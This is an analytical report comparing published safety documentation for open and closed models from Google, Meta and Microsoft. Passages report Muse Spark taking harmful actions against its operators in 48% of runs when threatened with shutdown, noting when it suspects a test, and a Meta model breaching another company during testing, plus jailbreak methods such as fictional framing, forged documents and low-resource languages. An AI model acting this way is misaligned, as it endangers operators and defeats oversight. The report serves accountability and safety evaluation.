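For further detail, the card cites the November 2025 severe-risk report on Gemini 3 Pro. In that report, Google DeepMind says it chose its biological and chemical scenarios using published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement, and calls the resulting estimates of harm "highly uncertain". Google appears not to have published a separate report for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's frontier-safety page lists only the safety report for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model's test results are in a two-page table,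 and the reasoning behind the tests is in the report on its predecessor.

### Does Gemma get the same evaluations?

The technical report repeats the card's claim about safety evaluations almost word for word. The Google DeepMind product page makes a different claim, that Gemma 4 models undergo "the same rigorous infrastructure security protocols as our proprietary models". Infrastructure security usually means protecting the systems that build and store a model against theft and tampering. The claim could reassure a buyer that nobody altered the weights before Google published them, but it doesn't address how the model responds to a harmful request.

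In its safety results, Google compares Gemma 4 with earlier Gemma models and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro. The two sets of results have no model in common, so a reader can't tell whether the open model breaks Google's policies more often than the closed one. The best evidence for equal treatment would be scores for both models on the same safety tests, as OpenAI published for gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini.

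Gemma 4 plausibly went through much of the same content-safety testing as Gemini. Both cards cover text prompts, image prompts and unjustified refusals, and Google describes the policies behind the Gemma tests as those for its generative models in general. But Google reports a multilingual test and child-safety launch thresholds only for Gemini, although it trained Gemma 4 on more than 140 languages and puts child abuse material first in its list of prohibited content.

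Gemma and Gemini can't be compared on severe risks from the published documentation. Google may have run the tests and kept the results private. That would resemble the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google said it had tested when Fortune (2025) asked about the missing model card.

Google could have defended the omission in a paragraph by pointing to the stronger model. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below every critical level, and Gemma 4 comes from related research and is presumably weaker, so it should be below them too. This argument is reasonable, but it is weakest for cyber, where Gemini 3.1 Pro was past the alert threshold and Google relied on mitigations as well as the test result. It also assumes that nobody will make Gemma 4 more dangerous after release, and Google does not report testing this with hostile retraining, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

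Gemma 4 was not obviously too weak to be worth testing. A chart on the product page gives Gemma 4 31B an Arena score of 1451 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b a score of 1354. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Gemma's answer about 64% of the time. Arena measures what people like, which is a poor guide to danger, but OpenAI ran a full set of severe-risk tests on gpt-oss-120b despite its lower score.

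### What the framework requires of open models

Google's Frontier Safety Framework applies to both open and closed models, but its full assessment is mandatory only for "frontier" models. Google advertises "frontier-level performance at each size" in the Gemma card, but neither Gemma document makes clear whether the family counts as frontier under the framework.

If it isn't, the framework let Google decide whether to do even a lighter check based on the model's origins, size and general test scores. Google's statement that it upheld the framework would then be true even if it had run no severe-risk tests on Gemma 4.

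These rules come from version 3.1 of the framework, which Google published 15 days after the Gemma 4 card. Version 3.0, from September 2025, was in force when Google released Gemma 4. The list of changes between the two versions includes nothing about open weights.

The framework's provision for open weights applies only once a model has reached one of the danger thresholds. Google may then release the model to the public if safeguards bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level and Google adequately protects the weights against theft and tampering. Google can waive the protection of the weights, but not the safeguards, if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

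Most of the safeguards Google lists against misuse, such as monitoring, action against accounts and checks on users' identity, work only on a model that it hosts. Google acknowledges that users of open weights may remove any safeguards it trains into a model. To justify releasing an open model above a threshold, Google would probably have to rely on what other public models can already do, which the framework also lets it consider.

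Version 3.1 added a lower threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which covers models that could contribute to attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". The Gemini 3.1 Pro card predates version 3.1, and the Gemma 4 report came out three months after that version but doesn't mention it. Readers can't tell from these documents whether either model reaches the lower threshold.

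The framework commits Google to testing but not to publishing the results. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated risk to public safety, Google aims to tell governments. Google published no severe-risk result for Gemma 4, and not publishing one was consistent with the framework, whatever tests Google ran.

### Later Gemini cards

Google DeepMind's list of model cards has 13 Gemini entries dated later than the Gemma 4 card, compared with two Gemma entries, EmbeddingGemma 2 and DiffusionGemma. The Gemma 4 entry still has its April date. The later Gemini entries include Gemini 4 Argon, dated 13 October 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro is still the fairer match for Gemma 4, since Argon belongs to the newest Gemini generation and its card is dated more than six months after Gemma 4's.

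Several of the newer cards also rely on older ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* card, from May, refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for known limitations and acceptable uses. The *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card, from August, refers them to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for training-data processing, hardware and software. This saves Google work and keeps each card short, but a developer may have to read several documents to learn about one model. The Gemma 4 card is easier to use in that respect because its safety section is self-contained.

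### The filled grid

Both models get "conclusion only" for content safety because a score without its context counts as a conclusion in the grid, and Google reports changes for Gemini without the underlying rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro's misalignment tests measure whether the model can evade oversight and understand its situation, not whether it tends to deceive or flatter people, so they don't count as behaviour evaluations.

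| Item | Gemma 4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Content-safety evaluations | Conclusion only: improvement over earlier Gemma models, no rates, filters off | Conclusion only: changes since Gemini 3 Pro, no underlying rates |
| Severe-risk evaluations | Absent | Result with method, drawing on the Gemini 3 Pro report; no scores in the card for biology or cyber |
| Behaviour evaluations | Absent | Absent from the card |
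| Stated reasoning for release | Conclusion only: benefits outweigh risks | Result with method: below every critical level, with mitigations in place |

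## Meta: from Llama model cards to the Muse reports

Until April 2026, Meta's most capable models were open. That month it launched Muse Spark, a closed model with a safety report of more than 150 pages, and in October it released the weights of a later version as Muse Spark Open. Meta has therefore published safety documents for closed and open versions of nearly the same model, while the pairs from OpenAI and Google are of different models. Its older Llama documents also show how much it published when its most capable model was open.

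### Llama, when the flagship was open

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 with a long technical paper. The safety section has charts of how often the models broke Meta's content rules and how often they refused harmless requests. It also describes two experiments on severe risks.

Meta ran two experiments to test whether Llama 3.1 would help people plan or carry out attacks. In the first, 62 volunteers from inside the company, half of them experienced in offensive security, tried one hacking challenge with only the internet, then another of similar difficulty with the largest Llama 3.1 model as well. In the second, teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious chemical or biological attack, some with only the internet and others with Llama as well, and specialists graded the plans. Meta found no significant benefit from the model in either experiment, and judged that releasing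 it carried a low risk of making chemical or biological attacks more likely.

These experiments measured what people could do with the model, which a question-and-answer test can't. But a study of 62 people can easily miss a moderate benefit, and a written plan doesn't show that someone could build a weapon. Meta published enough detail for readers to raise these objections.

The Llama 4 model card, from April 2025, gives much less detail that a reader could dispute. Meta describes its safety training and red-teaming, and names chemical and biological weapons, child safety and cyber attacks as areas of special concern. The card concludes that the models do not plausibly enable catastrophic outcomes from cyber attacks, but gives no scores. It says that Meta used expert-designed tests for chemical and biological weapons, but doesn't report the results. Critics faulted the card at the time.

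Meta later published some biology scores for Llama 4 Maverick, the larger of the two models it released that April. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), which is about a closed model, includes them for comparison. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical laboratory problems, Maverick scored 26% and Muse Spark 50%. If Meta had included a similar score in the Llama 4 model card, it would have supported a claim that Llama 4 was too weak to be dangerous.

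Both Llama models were open flagships, so openness can't explain why the second had the thinner safety section. The lack of a policy can't explain it either, because Meta had adopted its Frontier AI Framework two months before it released Llama 4. Meta described the framework as a first iteration that it expected to update.

### The scaling framework

In the summer of 2025, The Decoder reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was taking a more cautious approach to open release, and that Meta did not seem to plan on releasing its most advanced models. On 8 April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The model runs the Meta AI assistant.

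On the same day, Meta replaced its framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, introduced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new framework added loss of control to the two older areas, cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta also promised a "Safety & Preparedness Report" for its most capable models, with test results, the reasons for each release decision and the limitations it was still working on. The standards apply to frontier models "whether they're open, controlled API access, or closed".

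The framework works backwards from disasters. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta lists three catastrophic outcomes:

- people with low or moderate skill obtain weapons of low or medium impact;
- skilled groups obtain high-impact weapons equivalent to known ones;
- skilled groups develop biological weapons with new capabilities.

Meta sets out five threat scenarios, such as a small cell learning enough science to complete a complex laboratory procedure. It then tests the model without safeguards. A model that could "substantially contribute" to any scenario counts as "high risk", and Meta may release it only after safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

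So a release decision depends on two judgements, one about the model and one about its safeguards. The judgement about the model should be the same whether the model is open or closed, but the judgement about safeguards can differ a lot because many safeguards work only on a service the developer runs.

### The Muse Spark report

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, has 56 pages on severe risks, 23 on attempts to make the model misbehave, 44 on its behaviour and about ten on content safety. Most tables also give scores for three closed rivals: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Meta tested the model on its own, inside the Meta AI product, and as a "helpful-only" version without alignment training, which shows what the model can do when it isn't inclined to refuse.

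Meta concluded that Muse Spark without safeguards was high risk for chemical and biological weapons. It scored far above human experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. It also did well on tests of what Meta calls "bottlenecks", the difficult steps in acquiring, producing and delivering a weapon. For these Meta used three open models as the comparison, which its summary table labels only A, B and C:

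| Bottleneck test (score) | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

These scores are relevant to the later decision to open the weights. Model A tied with Muse Spark on one test, beat it on another and trailed it on the third. OpenAI used results like these to argue that gpt-oss would add little to what open models could already do. Meta could have made a similar argument for Muse Spark, although the model's other biology scores suggest a larger gap. On the virology test, the open Chinese model Kimi K2.5 scored 42%, eight points below Muse Spark.

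Meta rated the cyber risk as moderate or lower because Muse Spark was clearly behind its rivals. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, it solved 65% at the first attempt, while Anthropic had reported 93% for Claude Opus 4.6 on nearly the same set. Muse Spark solved none of the ten scenarios in a harder test.

Meta also rated the risk of loss of control as moderate or lower, but with more reservations. One test gives a model reasons to harm its operators, such as a threat of being shut down. Muse Spark took harmful actions in 48% of runs, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. Meta considered this acceptable partly because the model lacked the skill to do sustained work on its own or to evade a monitor. That reasoning is sound for a given model at a given time, but it weakens as models become more capable.

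### What the safeguards do

After the "high risk" finding, Meta relied on three kinds of safeguard. The system refuses dangerous requests about chemistry and biology, Meta detects and deters persistent misuse, and Meta monitors users' behaviour over long periods for signs of a serious threat. Meta withholds the details because they could help someone get round the safeguards, but it publishes refusal scores as evidence that the refusals work.

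On BioTIER, a test of refusals in biology, Muse Spark refused 98% of requests, compared with 95% for Claude Opus 4.6, 75% for GPT-5.4 and 59% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Muse Spark refused 99% on a similar test about chemical agents.

Meta ran the refusal tests on its deployed system, with the product's safeguards in place, but tested the rival models through their paid interfaces, which leave out any extra guardrails in the rivals' own apps. Some of Muse Spark's lead may therefore come from filters around the model. This matters a great deal to anyone trying to predict how the weights would behave alone, though not to people using Meta AI, where the filters are always present.

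Elsewhere Meta scores the model and the product separately, and the product does better on some tests and worse on others. Muse Spark flattered users in 63% of cases on Meta's own test, compared with 50% for Meta AI in its "Thinking" mode. The model wrongly refused 11% of harmless questions about computer security, compared with 30% for Meta AI's faster mode. A developer with only the weights would get a model that flatters users more but refuses fewer of these harmless questions.

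### Limits that Meta reports

Meta reports several weaknesses in Muse Spark. An attacking AI that adapted its approach over several messages got the model to break the content policy 45% of the time, compared with 38% for GPT-5.4 and 32% for Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Spark also did worse than GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on two outside benchmarks of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. On Meta's internal test of such attacks during research tasks, it did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro but worse than the other two. Meta says it did much of this testing in anticipation of uses that Meta AI did not yet allow.

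Muse Spark often wrote in its reasoning that it suspected a test, as Apollo Research also found. It did so in 20% of samples on public benchmarks and 2% on Meta's internal ones. This makes the good results harder to trust, because a model that recognises a test might behave better than usual. Meta looked for this in 20 evaluations and found an effect in three, none of which concerned dangerous abilities or influenced the release decision. Meta adds that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests can't rule this out.

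In the content-safety chapter, Meta describes tests across many categories of harm, languages and kinds of input, and says that Meta AI met internal thresholds based partly on competitors' performance. Surprisingly, it does "not provide quantitative results in this report". The jailbreak scores partly make up for this because they measure violations of the same policy, but they cover only responses to an attacker. A parent or a school would care more about the rate of violations in ordinary use, and Meta published charts of that for Llama 3.1.

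### Two more closed reports

In June Meta launched Muse Spark Contemplating, a mode in which several copies of the model work on a problem together. Its report is much shorter because Meta repeated only the tests where extra reasoning might change the result. Meta ran no new tests of hacking with tools because users could use the mode only through a chat window. The refusal score on BioTIER fell from 98% to 95%, and the score for honesty under pressure fell from 89% to 83%. Meta judged both risk ratings and safeguards unchanged.

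Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) followed on 9 July, when the company began selling access to outside developers. The updated model was much better at hacking, and Meta could no longer rule out "high risk" for cyber before safeguards. It extended the monitoring and refusals it had used for biology to cover cyber misuse.

The report repeats many scores for the original Muse Spark, now called 1.0, beside those for 1.1. Several differ from the scores that Meta had published in April:

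| Test (percent) | Muse Spark, April report | Muse Spark, July report | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench challenges solved | 65.4 | 65.4 | 92.9 |
| Successful jailbreaks, StrongREJECT v2 | 44.6 | 25.2 | 0.5 |
| Successful prompt injections, AgentDojo | 11.7 | 11.9 | 0.7 |
| Harmful actions, agentic misalignment | 47.7 | 47.7 | 1.1 |
| Flattery, internal test | 62.9 | 57.9 | 49.2 |
| Biological design tools, average score | 46.2 | 39.2 | 55.2 |

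The jailbreak score for the same model fell by almost 20 points between the two reports. The score Meta reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro on that test also fell, from 82% to 51%, which suggests that the attack or the scoring changed. Comparing the April figure with the July figure for version 1.1 would therefore overstate the improvement. The improvement is still very large on the July figures alone, and Meta deserves credit for printing the old model's scores next to the new one's. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro card gives only the change since the previous model, without either model's score.

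The July report drops the chapter on content safety and adds one on general performance. It refers readers to the April report for the bottleneck tests. It also includes a new test of whether a coding agent takes growing risks, and long interviews with the model about its guidelines and its situation.

The testing of version 1.1 as an agent is the most useful part for readers interested in open weights. Meta tested the model without external defences, so that "any resistance comes from the model itself", and told developers to add their own controls, such as a strict list of permitted tools. OpenAI gave similar advice with gpt-oss. The July results show that a model can be robust without a surrounding system, at least against the attacks Meta tried and if nobody alters the weights.

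### The return to open weights

In May 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that Muse Spark was not suitable for open release. The April report is consistent with that view, because Meta had found the model high risk before safeguards, and two of its three kinds of safeguard relied on monitoring and responding to users.

By August the company had changed course. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026) reported that Meta had released an open model called Muse Glimmer and promised the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, and Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, meaning it trained the smaller model on the larger one's outputs. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows almost any use.

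The larger release came on 15 October. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, about 27 times as many as Glimmer, but uses only 42 billion of them to produce each word or part of a word. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. The two computers cost far more than the single graphics card that gpt-oss-120b needs, but a small company or a determined individual could afford them. Seven outside services also host the model, and they decide whether and how to monitor its use there.

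The open model differs from the closed versions. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), which Meta staff wrote, describes it as the August version with additional safety training. The open model has the same base model as Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta launched in September and kept closed. A base model is the result of the first and largest stage of training, before a developer teaches it how to behave. Most of the knowledge that matters for severe risks comes from that stage, so the open and closed versions probably have much the same knowledge of biology and computer security.

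### Muse Spark 1.2 documented twice

Meta appears not to have published a separate safety report for Muse Spark 1.2, a closed model. The closest thing to one is the July report on version 1.1. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, quotes Meta's description of 1.2 as a coding-focused update to 1.1, with much more computing power spent on training for coding. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* mentions a methodology document for the new model's performance scores.

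It is a reasonable substitute on most subjects but is weakest on cybersecurity, where Meta already could not rule out high risk for version 1.1. Finding and fixing software faults uses many of the same skills as finding and exploiting them, so extra coding training may well have made version 1.2 better at hacking. The July scores would then be too low for version 1.2.

The July report gives scores for each area of severe risk, gives the ratings that apply before and after safeguards, and compares the model with three rivals. In the launch post for Muse Spark Open, Meta says that it evaluated the model for "the most severe risks" and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". The post doesn't say whether the model was high risk before safeguards. It says that detailed results are in the model card and that a full evaluation report will follow.

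The difference is similar for content safety. The launch post's only sentence on results is that they "demonstrate strong safeguards across risk categories measured". Meta used almost the same words in April about the closed Muse Spark, whose safeguards also included the product's filters. Comparing the refusal rates of the open model and the closed 1.2 on the same requests, with no filters on either, would show what the extra training achieved.

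The July report covers honesty, flattery, scheming and whether the model notices that it is being tested. The launch post covers none of these. Additional safety training could have improved or worsened any of them. It might also have increased unnecessary refusals, since the closed product with more safeguards refused more harmless questions.

The two sets of documents should differ most in their stated reasoning, because the closed reports depend on assumptions that an open release removes. In April and June, Meta left out hostile retraining because, it said, users had no access to the weights. It postponed a full assessment of novel biological weapons until a future release made one necessary. The June report prioritized dangers that could arise in a chat window over those that needed tools "available only through API access or open-weight release". In July, Meta treated its paid interface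 as the upper limit on risk because it gave users more freedom than any of the company's other products, but downloadable weights give them even more.

Meta had also committed to further reports if it released the model "in substantially different contexts", and releasing open weights clearly qualifies. A complete safety case for Muse Spark Open would have to re-examine each of those assumptions rather than only report new scores on the old tests.

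### Why Meta changed its mind

Meta's clearest explanation is the additional safety training. The PyTorch post says this training was meant to make the model more robust against misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails". Jailbreaks succeeded 25% of the time against version 1.0 and less than 1% of the time against version 1.1, which suggests that training can greatly improve robustness.

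But the training can strengthen only the refusals. It can't replace long-term monitoring or the detection of persistent offenders. Meta's launch post also recommends software for tuning the model further. This is normal for an open release and useful to honest developers, but the same kind of software would also help someone remove the refusals.

The second explanation is that the model met the framework's thresholds. If Muse Spark Open was high risk before safeguards, as versions 1.0 and 1.1 were in biology, Meta must have decided that trained refusals alone reduced the risk to moderate. If it was not, Meta must have either reduced the model's dangerous knowledge or changed how the company assesses risk. A reduction in dangerous knowledge would be more reassuring than reliance on refusals.

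Meta may also have changed the thresholds. Its October post refers to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", while the April and July reports use the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. In the post, Meta doesn't explain what, if anything, changed besides the name, and it refers readers to a separate article for the considerations specific to open weights. The meaning of "met the thresholds" depends on whether the thresholds changed. Meta could also have given more weight to what rival open models can already do, as its bottleneck scores might have justified, but it doesn't make that argument in the launch post.

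Meta's leaders have given broader reasons for openness. Zuckerberg's August essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, proposes "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and objects to the idea that safety requires an extreme concentration of power. This argument is about who should control powerful AI. Even if it is correct, it does not settle whether a particular set of weights would help someone make a weapon.

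Wang's view in October was less sweeping. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports him saying that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives. He also expects open models to dominate the industry and wants their development to stay centred in the United States. On this account, Wang had not really reversed his May position. Muse Spark was Meta's best model in May, but by October the company had a stronger one to keep closed.

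That stronger model is Muse Wonder, which Meta launched shortly before Muse Spark Open. Kitson reports that Meta presents it as a frontier model but has released no performance data for it. If Meta routinely opens a model once it has a better one, the safety documents for its closed models will often describe models that the public can download a few months later. That would be a good reason to include open-weight assumptions in the closed reports from the start.

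Meta says it is spending more on safety as its models improve. In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), Wang said the company had not yet had to pause any work over safety concerns. Axios also mentions that a Meta model breached another company during testing after a contractor gave it internet access. Meta promised in the April report that its reports on future frontier models would cover relevant incidents during development, so whether it reports this incident is a fair test of how much it will disclose.

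### The filled grid

Glimmer is too small to match with any of the closed Muse models, so it is not in the grid. The marks for Muse Spark Open are based only on the launch post. Meta puts its detailed results in the model card, which could earn higher marks.

| Item | Llama 3.1 (open, 2024) | Llama 4 (open, 2025) | Muse Spark 1.0 and 1.1 (closed, 2026) | Muse Spark Open (launch post, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
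| Content-safety evaluations | Result with method | Conclusion only: training and red-teaming described, no rates | Result with method for jailbreaks; conclusion only for ordinary requests | Conclusion only: "strong safeguards" |
| Severe-risk evaluations | Result with method: two experiments with human participants | Conclusion only for cyber; no finding for chemical and biological weapons | Result with method, without hostile retraining in the 1.0 report | Conclusion only: thresholds met |
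| Behaviour evaluations | Absent for deception and flattery | Absent for deception and flattery | Result with method | Absent |
| Stated reasoning for release | Result with method: no significant benefit to attackers | Conclusion only | Result with method: high risk reduced by safeguards, some of them undisclosed | Conclusion only: extra safety training and thresholds met |

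## Microsoft: Phi beside the MAI models

Microsoft is the hardest of the four firms to compare, because for years the open and closed models it offered came from different companies. Its main in-house language models were the small, open-weight Phi family. The main closed model in its Copilot products came from OpenAI, which also wrote the safety documents for it, including the GPT-5 system card. Comparing those documents with Phi's would not have isolated the effect of openness, because different firms wrote them.

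That changed in 2026. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that a revised agreement left Microsoft free to compete directly with OpenAI. On 2 June, its Microsoft AI division announced MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model it had trained from scratch (Microsoft AI, *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1*, 2026). The model is closed. LLM Reference's *MAI-Thinking-1* page lists its weights as "Not released", and Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* lists Microsoft's own cloud service as the only distribution channel.

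Microsoft released its newest Phi model, Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, in early March 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026), close to the release of MAI-Thinking-1. The Phi model is much smaller, with 15 billion parameters. MAI-Thinking-1 has about a trillion and uses 35 billion of them at a time.

### Phi's safety sections

In July 2024 Microsoft described the safety training of Phi-3 as a "break-fix" cycle. Staff collected examples of safe behaviour, trained the model on them and ran benchmarks. The company's red team then attacked the model, and staff used the failures it found to guide the next round of training data. Microsoft repeated this cycle several times before release. The approach suits open weights, but it mainly fixes the kinds of failure testers think to look for.

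The December 2024 technical report on Phi-4 gives failure rates. Microsoft used GPT-4o to hold simulated conversations with the model and grade its replies. In the jailbreak conversations, about 7% of Phi-4's replies were harmful, compared with 11% for the Phi-3 model of the same size. But Phi-4 did worse when asked to continue a harmful text, failing nearly 4% of the time compared with 1% for Phi-3. The red team spent two weeks on the model and found that it behaved much like Phi-3. Microsoft trained out several problems and said the model needed further red-teaming across more kinds of harm. It put the weights on Hugging Face on 8 January 2025, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft releases full Phi-4 model with weights under MIT license* (2024).

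The report on Phi-4-reasoning followed in April 2025. It includes results from ToxiGen, a test of whether a model can tell hateful statements from neutral ones. Phi-4-reasoning recognised 87% of the hateful statements, up from 73% for Phi-4, but its accuracy on neutral ones fell from 90% to 85%. A model can recognise hate speech and still write it on request, so this score is weak evidence of what the model would do for a malicious user.

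None of these three documents contains a severe-risk evaluation.

They are also vague about training data. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Phi* entry, there is no information on the datasets beyond "very generic claims about filtering for high quality" and the heavy use of synthetic data. Microsoft discloses more about the training data of its closed model, MAI-Thinking-1. The model's technical report describes the sources and filtering of its training text at length, and Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Data Summary* covers the same subject.

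The older results can't replace tests of the March 2026 model, because it has new capabilities. It accepts images and can locate buttons and menus on a screen, and its developers recommend it as a base for agents that operate computers. Such an agent is exposed to prompt injection in a way that the text-only Phi-4 was not.

Microsoft is also replacing Phi models in Edge and Windows. Faisal (2026) reports in *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model* that in November 2026 the company released the weights of Aion Instruct, a model with 2.3 billion parameters, and made it Edge's built-in model in place of Phi-4-mini. Al-Joundi (2026) writes in *Microsoft Aion Instruct* that it will also replace Phi Silica in Windows.

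### What Microsoft reports for MAI-Thinking-1

The model card contains almost no safety information. Six of its fields, including the one for the acceptable use policy, contain only "The provider has not supplied this information." For safety evaluations, it refers readers to the technical report, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), which is much more detailed.

The report explains how Microsoft balanced safety against helpfulness in training. One AI judge checked whether each reply broke company policy, while a separate model, trained on human preferences, scored its quality. Adding the two scores would have been dangerous because, in an audit, 88% of the replies that broke policy still scored at least 3 out of 5 for quality. Microsoft therefore gave any reply that broke policy the lowest possible reward, regardless of its quality score.

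To test the result, Microsoft built about 9,500 jailbreak prompts from 2,500 harmful scenarios and compared the model with three rivals:

| Successful attacks (percent, lower is better) | MAI-Thinking-1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rewording or a template | 4.4 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| Several techniques combined, or other languages | 17.6 | 13.9 | 17.4 | 15.0 |
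| Attacks that adapt to the model's replies | 26.8 | 32.3 | 25.1 | 26.4 |

The rivals' scores reflect their providers' own safety filters. If Microsoft ran MAI-Thinking-1 without filters, as the note implies, the comparison understates how well the model resists attacks. Meta's comparison for Muse Spark had the opposite bias, since Meta tested its own product with safeguards in place.

These rates aren't comparable with the 7% for Phi-4 because the tests used different attacks and graders. Like Google with Gemma and Gemini, Microsoft has published no test that covers both its open and its closed model.

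Microsoft also compared MAI-Thinking-1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in eight categories, on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It reports favourable results in five, where its model did better on one or both measures. One of the largest gains was in the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Like Google's content tests for Gemma, the comparison measures whether a model refuses requests rather than what dangerous knowledge it has.

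Microsoft's own testers ran more than 2,170 attack scenarios over 15 rounds, with five to ten conversation turns per scenario. Most of the successful attacks used one of six approaches, including fictional framing, claims to be a qualified professional and forged official documents. Microsoft then used the failures in further training, as it had with Phi-3. Successful attacks in the highest-priority categories fell by about 22% overall, with larger falls for jailbreaks (44%) and hate (43%). Microsoft does not report the underlying rates, just as Google did not for Gemma 4.

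Outside contractors and Microsoft's AI Red Team, which is separate from the developers, then tested the model again. They found that it would answer requests it reliably refused in English when they were made in Yoruba, Khmer or one of four other languages. Microsoft added training data in those languages and says this closed "a significant portion" of the gap, but gives no figure.

The report calls structured tests of dangerous capabilities "out of scope for this release". Microsoft therefore published no severe-risk results for its closed reasoning model either, though it did disclose the omission. The report includes a test of whether the model writes insecure code, but this measures accidental flaws in a customer's software, not the ability to attack other people's software.

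Its honesty tests cover popular misconceptions and unsupported factual claims, and Microsoft found the model about equal to Sonnet 4.6 on both. They don't cover deliberate deception or flattery. In September Microsoft opened a public consultation on *Humanist AI in practice* (2026), a code of conduct for its MAI models that could eventually serve as a standard for such tests.

Microsoft's account of the release decision has a weakness too. Every candidate version had to pass a fixed set of safety tests without doing worse than the last accepted version. But Microsoft based the pass mark on the trade-offs between safety, needless refusals and quality that its recent training runs had achieved. Passing therefore shows that a version is about as safe as the company could make it without losing much usefulness, but not that the remaining risk is acceptable. The report also leaves out the pass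 marks and the scores.

Microsoft's catalogue page for customers, *MAI-Thinking-1*, adds that the company has not evaluated the model for fully autonomous agents that act on untrusted material without human oversight or outside controls. Microsoft also makes whoever connects the model to tools responsible for securing them, much as OpenAI does with gpt-oss.

### A closed model built for hacking problems

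Microsoft AI's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* card, dated 27 July 2026, describes a model for finding and repairing security flaws in software. The model works inside a Microsoft scanning system codenamed MDASH, and only approved customers may use it. Attackers could use the same skills, so any safety assessment of the model has to consider severe risks.

The card includes benchmark scores. MDASH's score on CyberGym, a set of more than 1,500 tasks drawn from real software, rose from 88.4% to just under 96% when Microsoft replaced 80% of the system's models with this one. When Microsoft tested the model alone with simple tools, it scored 0.314 on a benchmark of attacks on web applications and zero on all three parts of ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can write working exploits.

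The zeros are less reassuring than they look because Microsoft ran these benchmarks on the finished model, with its safety training in place, and doesn't say in the card whether the model tried and failed or refused. McCaslin and colleagues criticised the same ambiguity in other reports.

The card describes the rest of the testing but reports few findings. The red team measured the model's ability to generate malware, find flaws in critical infrastructure and develop a complete exploit, and an automated system drew on more than a million jailbreak conversations. The card gives no scores or success rates for any of this. It says only that the model performs "well and comparably to other Microsoft models" on internal safety tests, and that an unnamed third party had no "critical-severity" findings, which doesn't rule out less severe ones. Microsoft also says it used training to remove material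 about weapons and other violence from the model, but it doesn't report how much remains.

Restricted access makes these gaps less serious than they would be for an open model. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) announced the model's successor, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, in November. Microsoft says the new model beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a related cyber benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task.

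### What the governance framework requires

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, revised in February 2026, tracks five dangerous abilities: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; advanced autonomy; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Microsoft added the last two in the revision, and the framework has no risk thresholds for them yet.

Microsoft assesses models in two stages. It first runs difficult general benchmarks, in areas such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, as an early warning. If a model shows frontier-level ability, Microsoft then tests it directly for the tracked abilities, including by fine-tuning it to bring out what it can do. It rates each ability low, medium, high or critical. For cyber attacks, "high" means the model could meaningfully help someone of low to medium skill mount a highly disruptive attack. Microsoft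 must bring a high or critical rating down to medium or lower before release, and it promises to pause if it can't.

Microsoft also says in the framework that it will publish a model's risk classification and relevant evaluations, except for hazardous or commercially sensitive details. This goes further than Google's framework, which commits the company to testing but not to publishing the results. But Microsoft's promise only helps readers when it has assessed a model under the framework, and neither the MAI-Thinking-1 report nor the MAI-Cyber-1-Flash card gives a risk classification.

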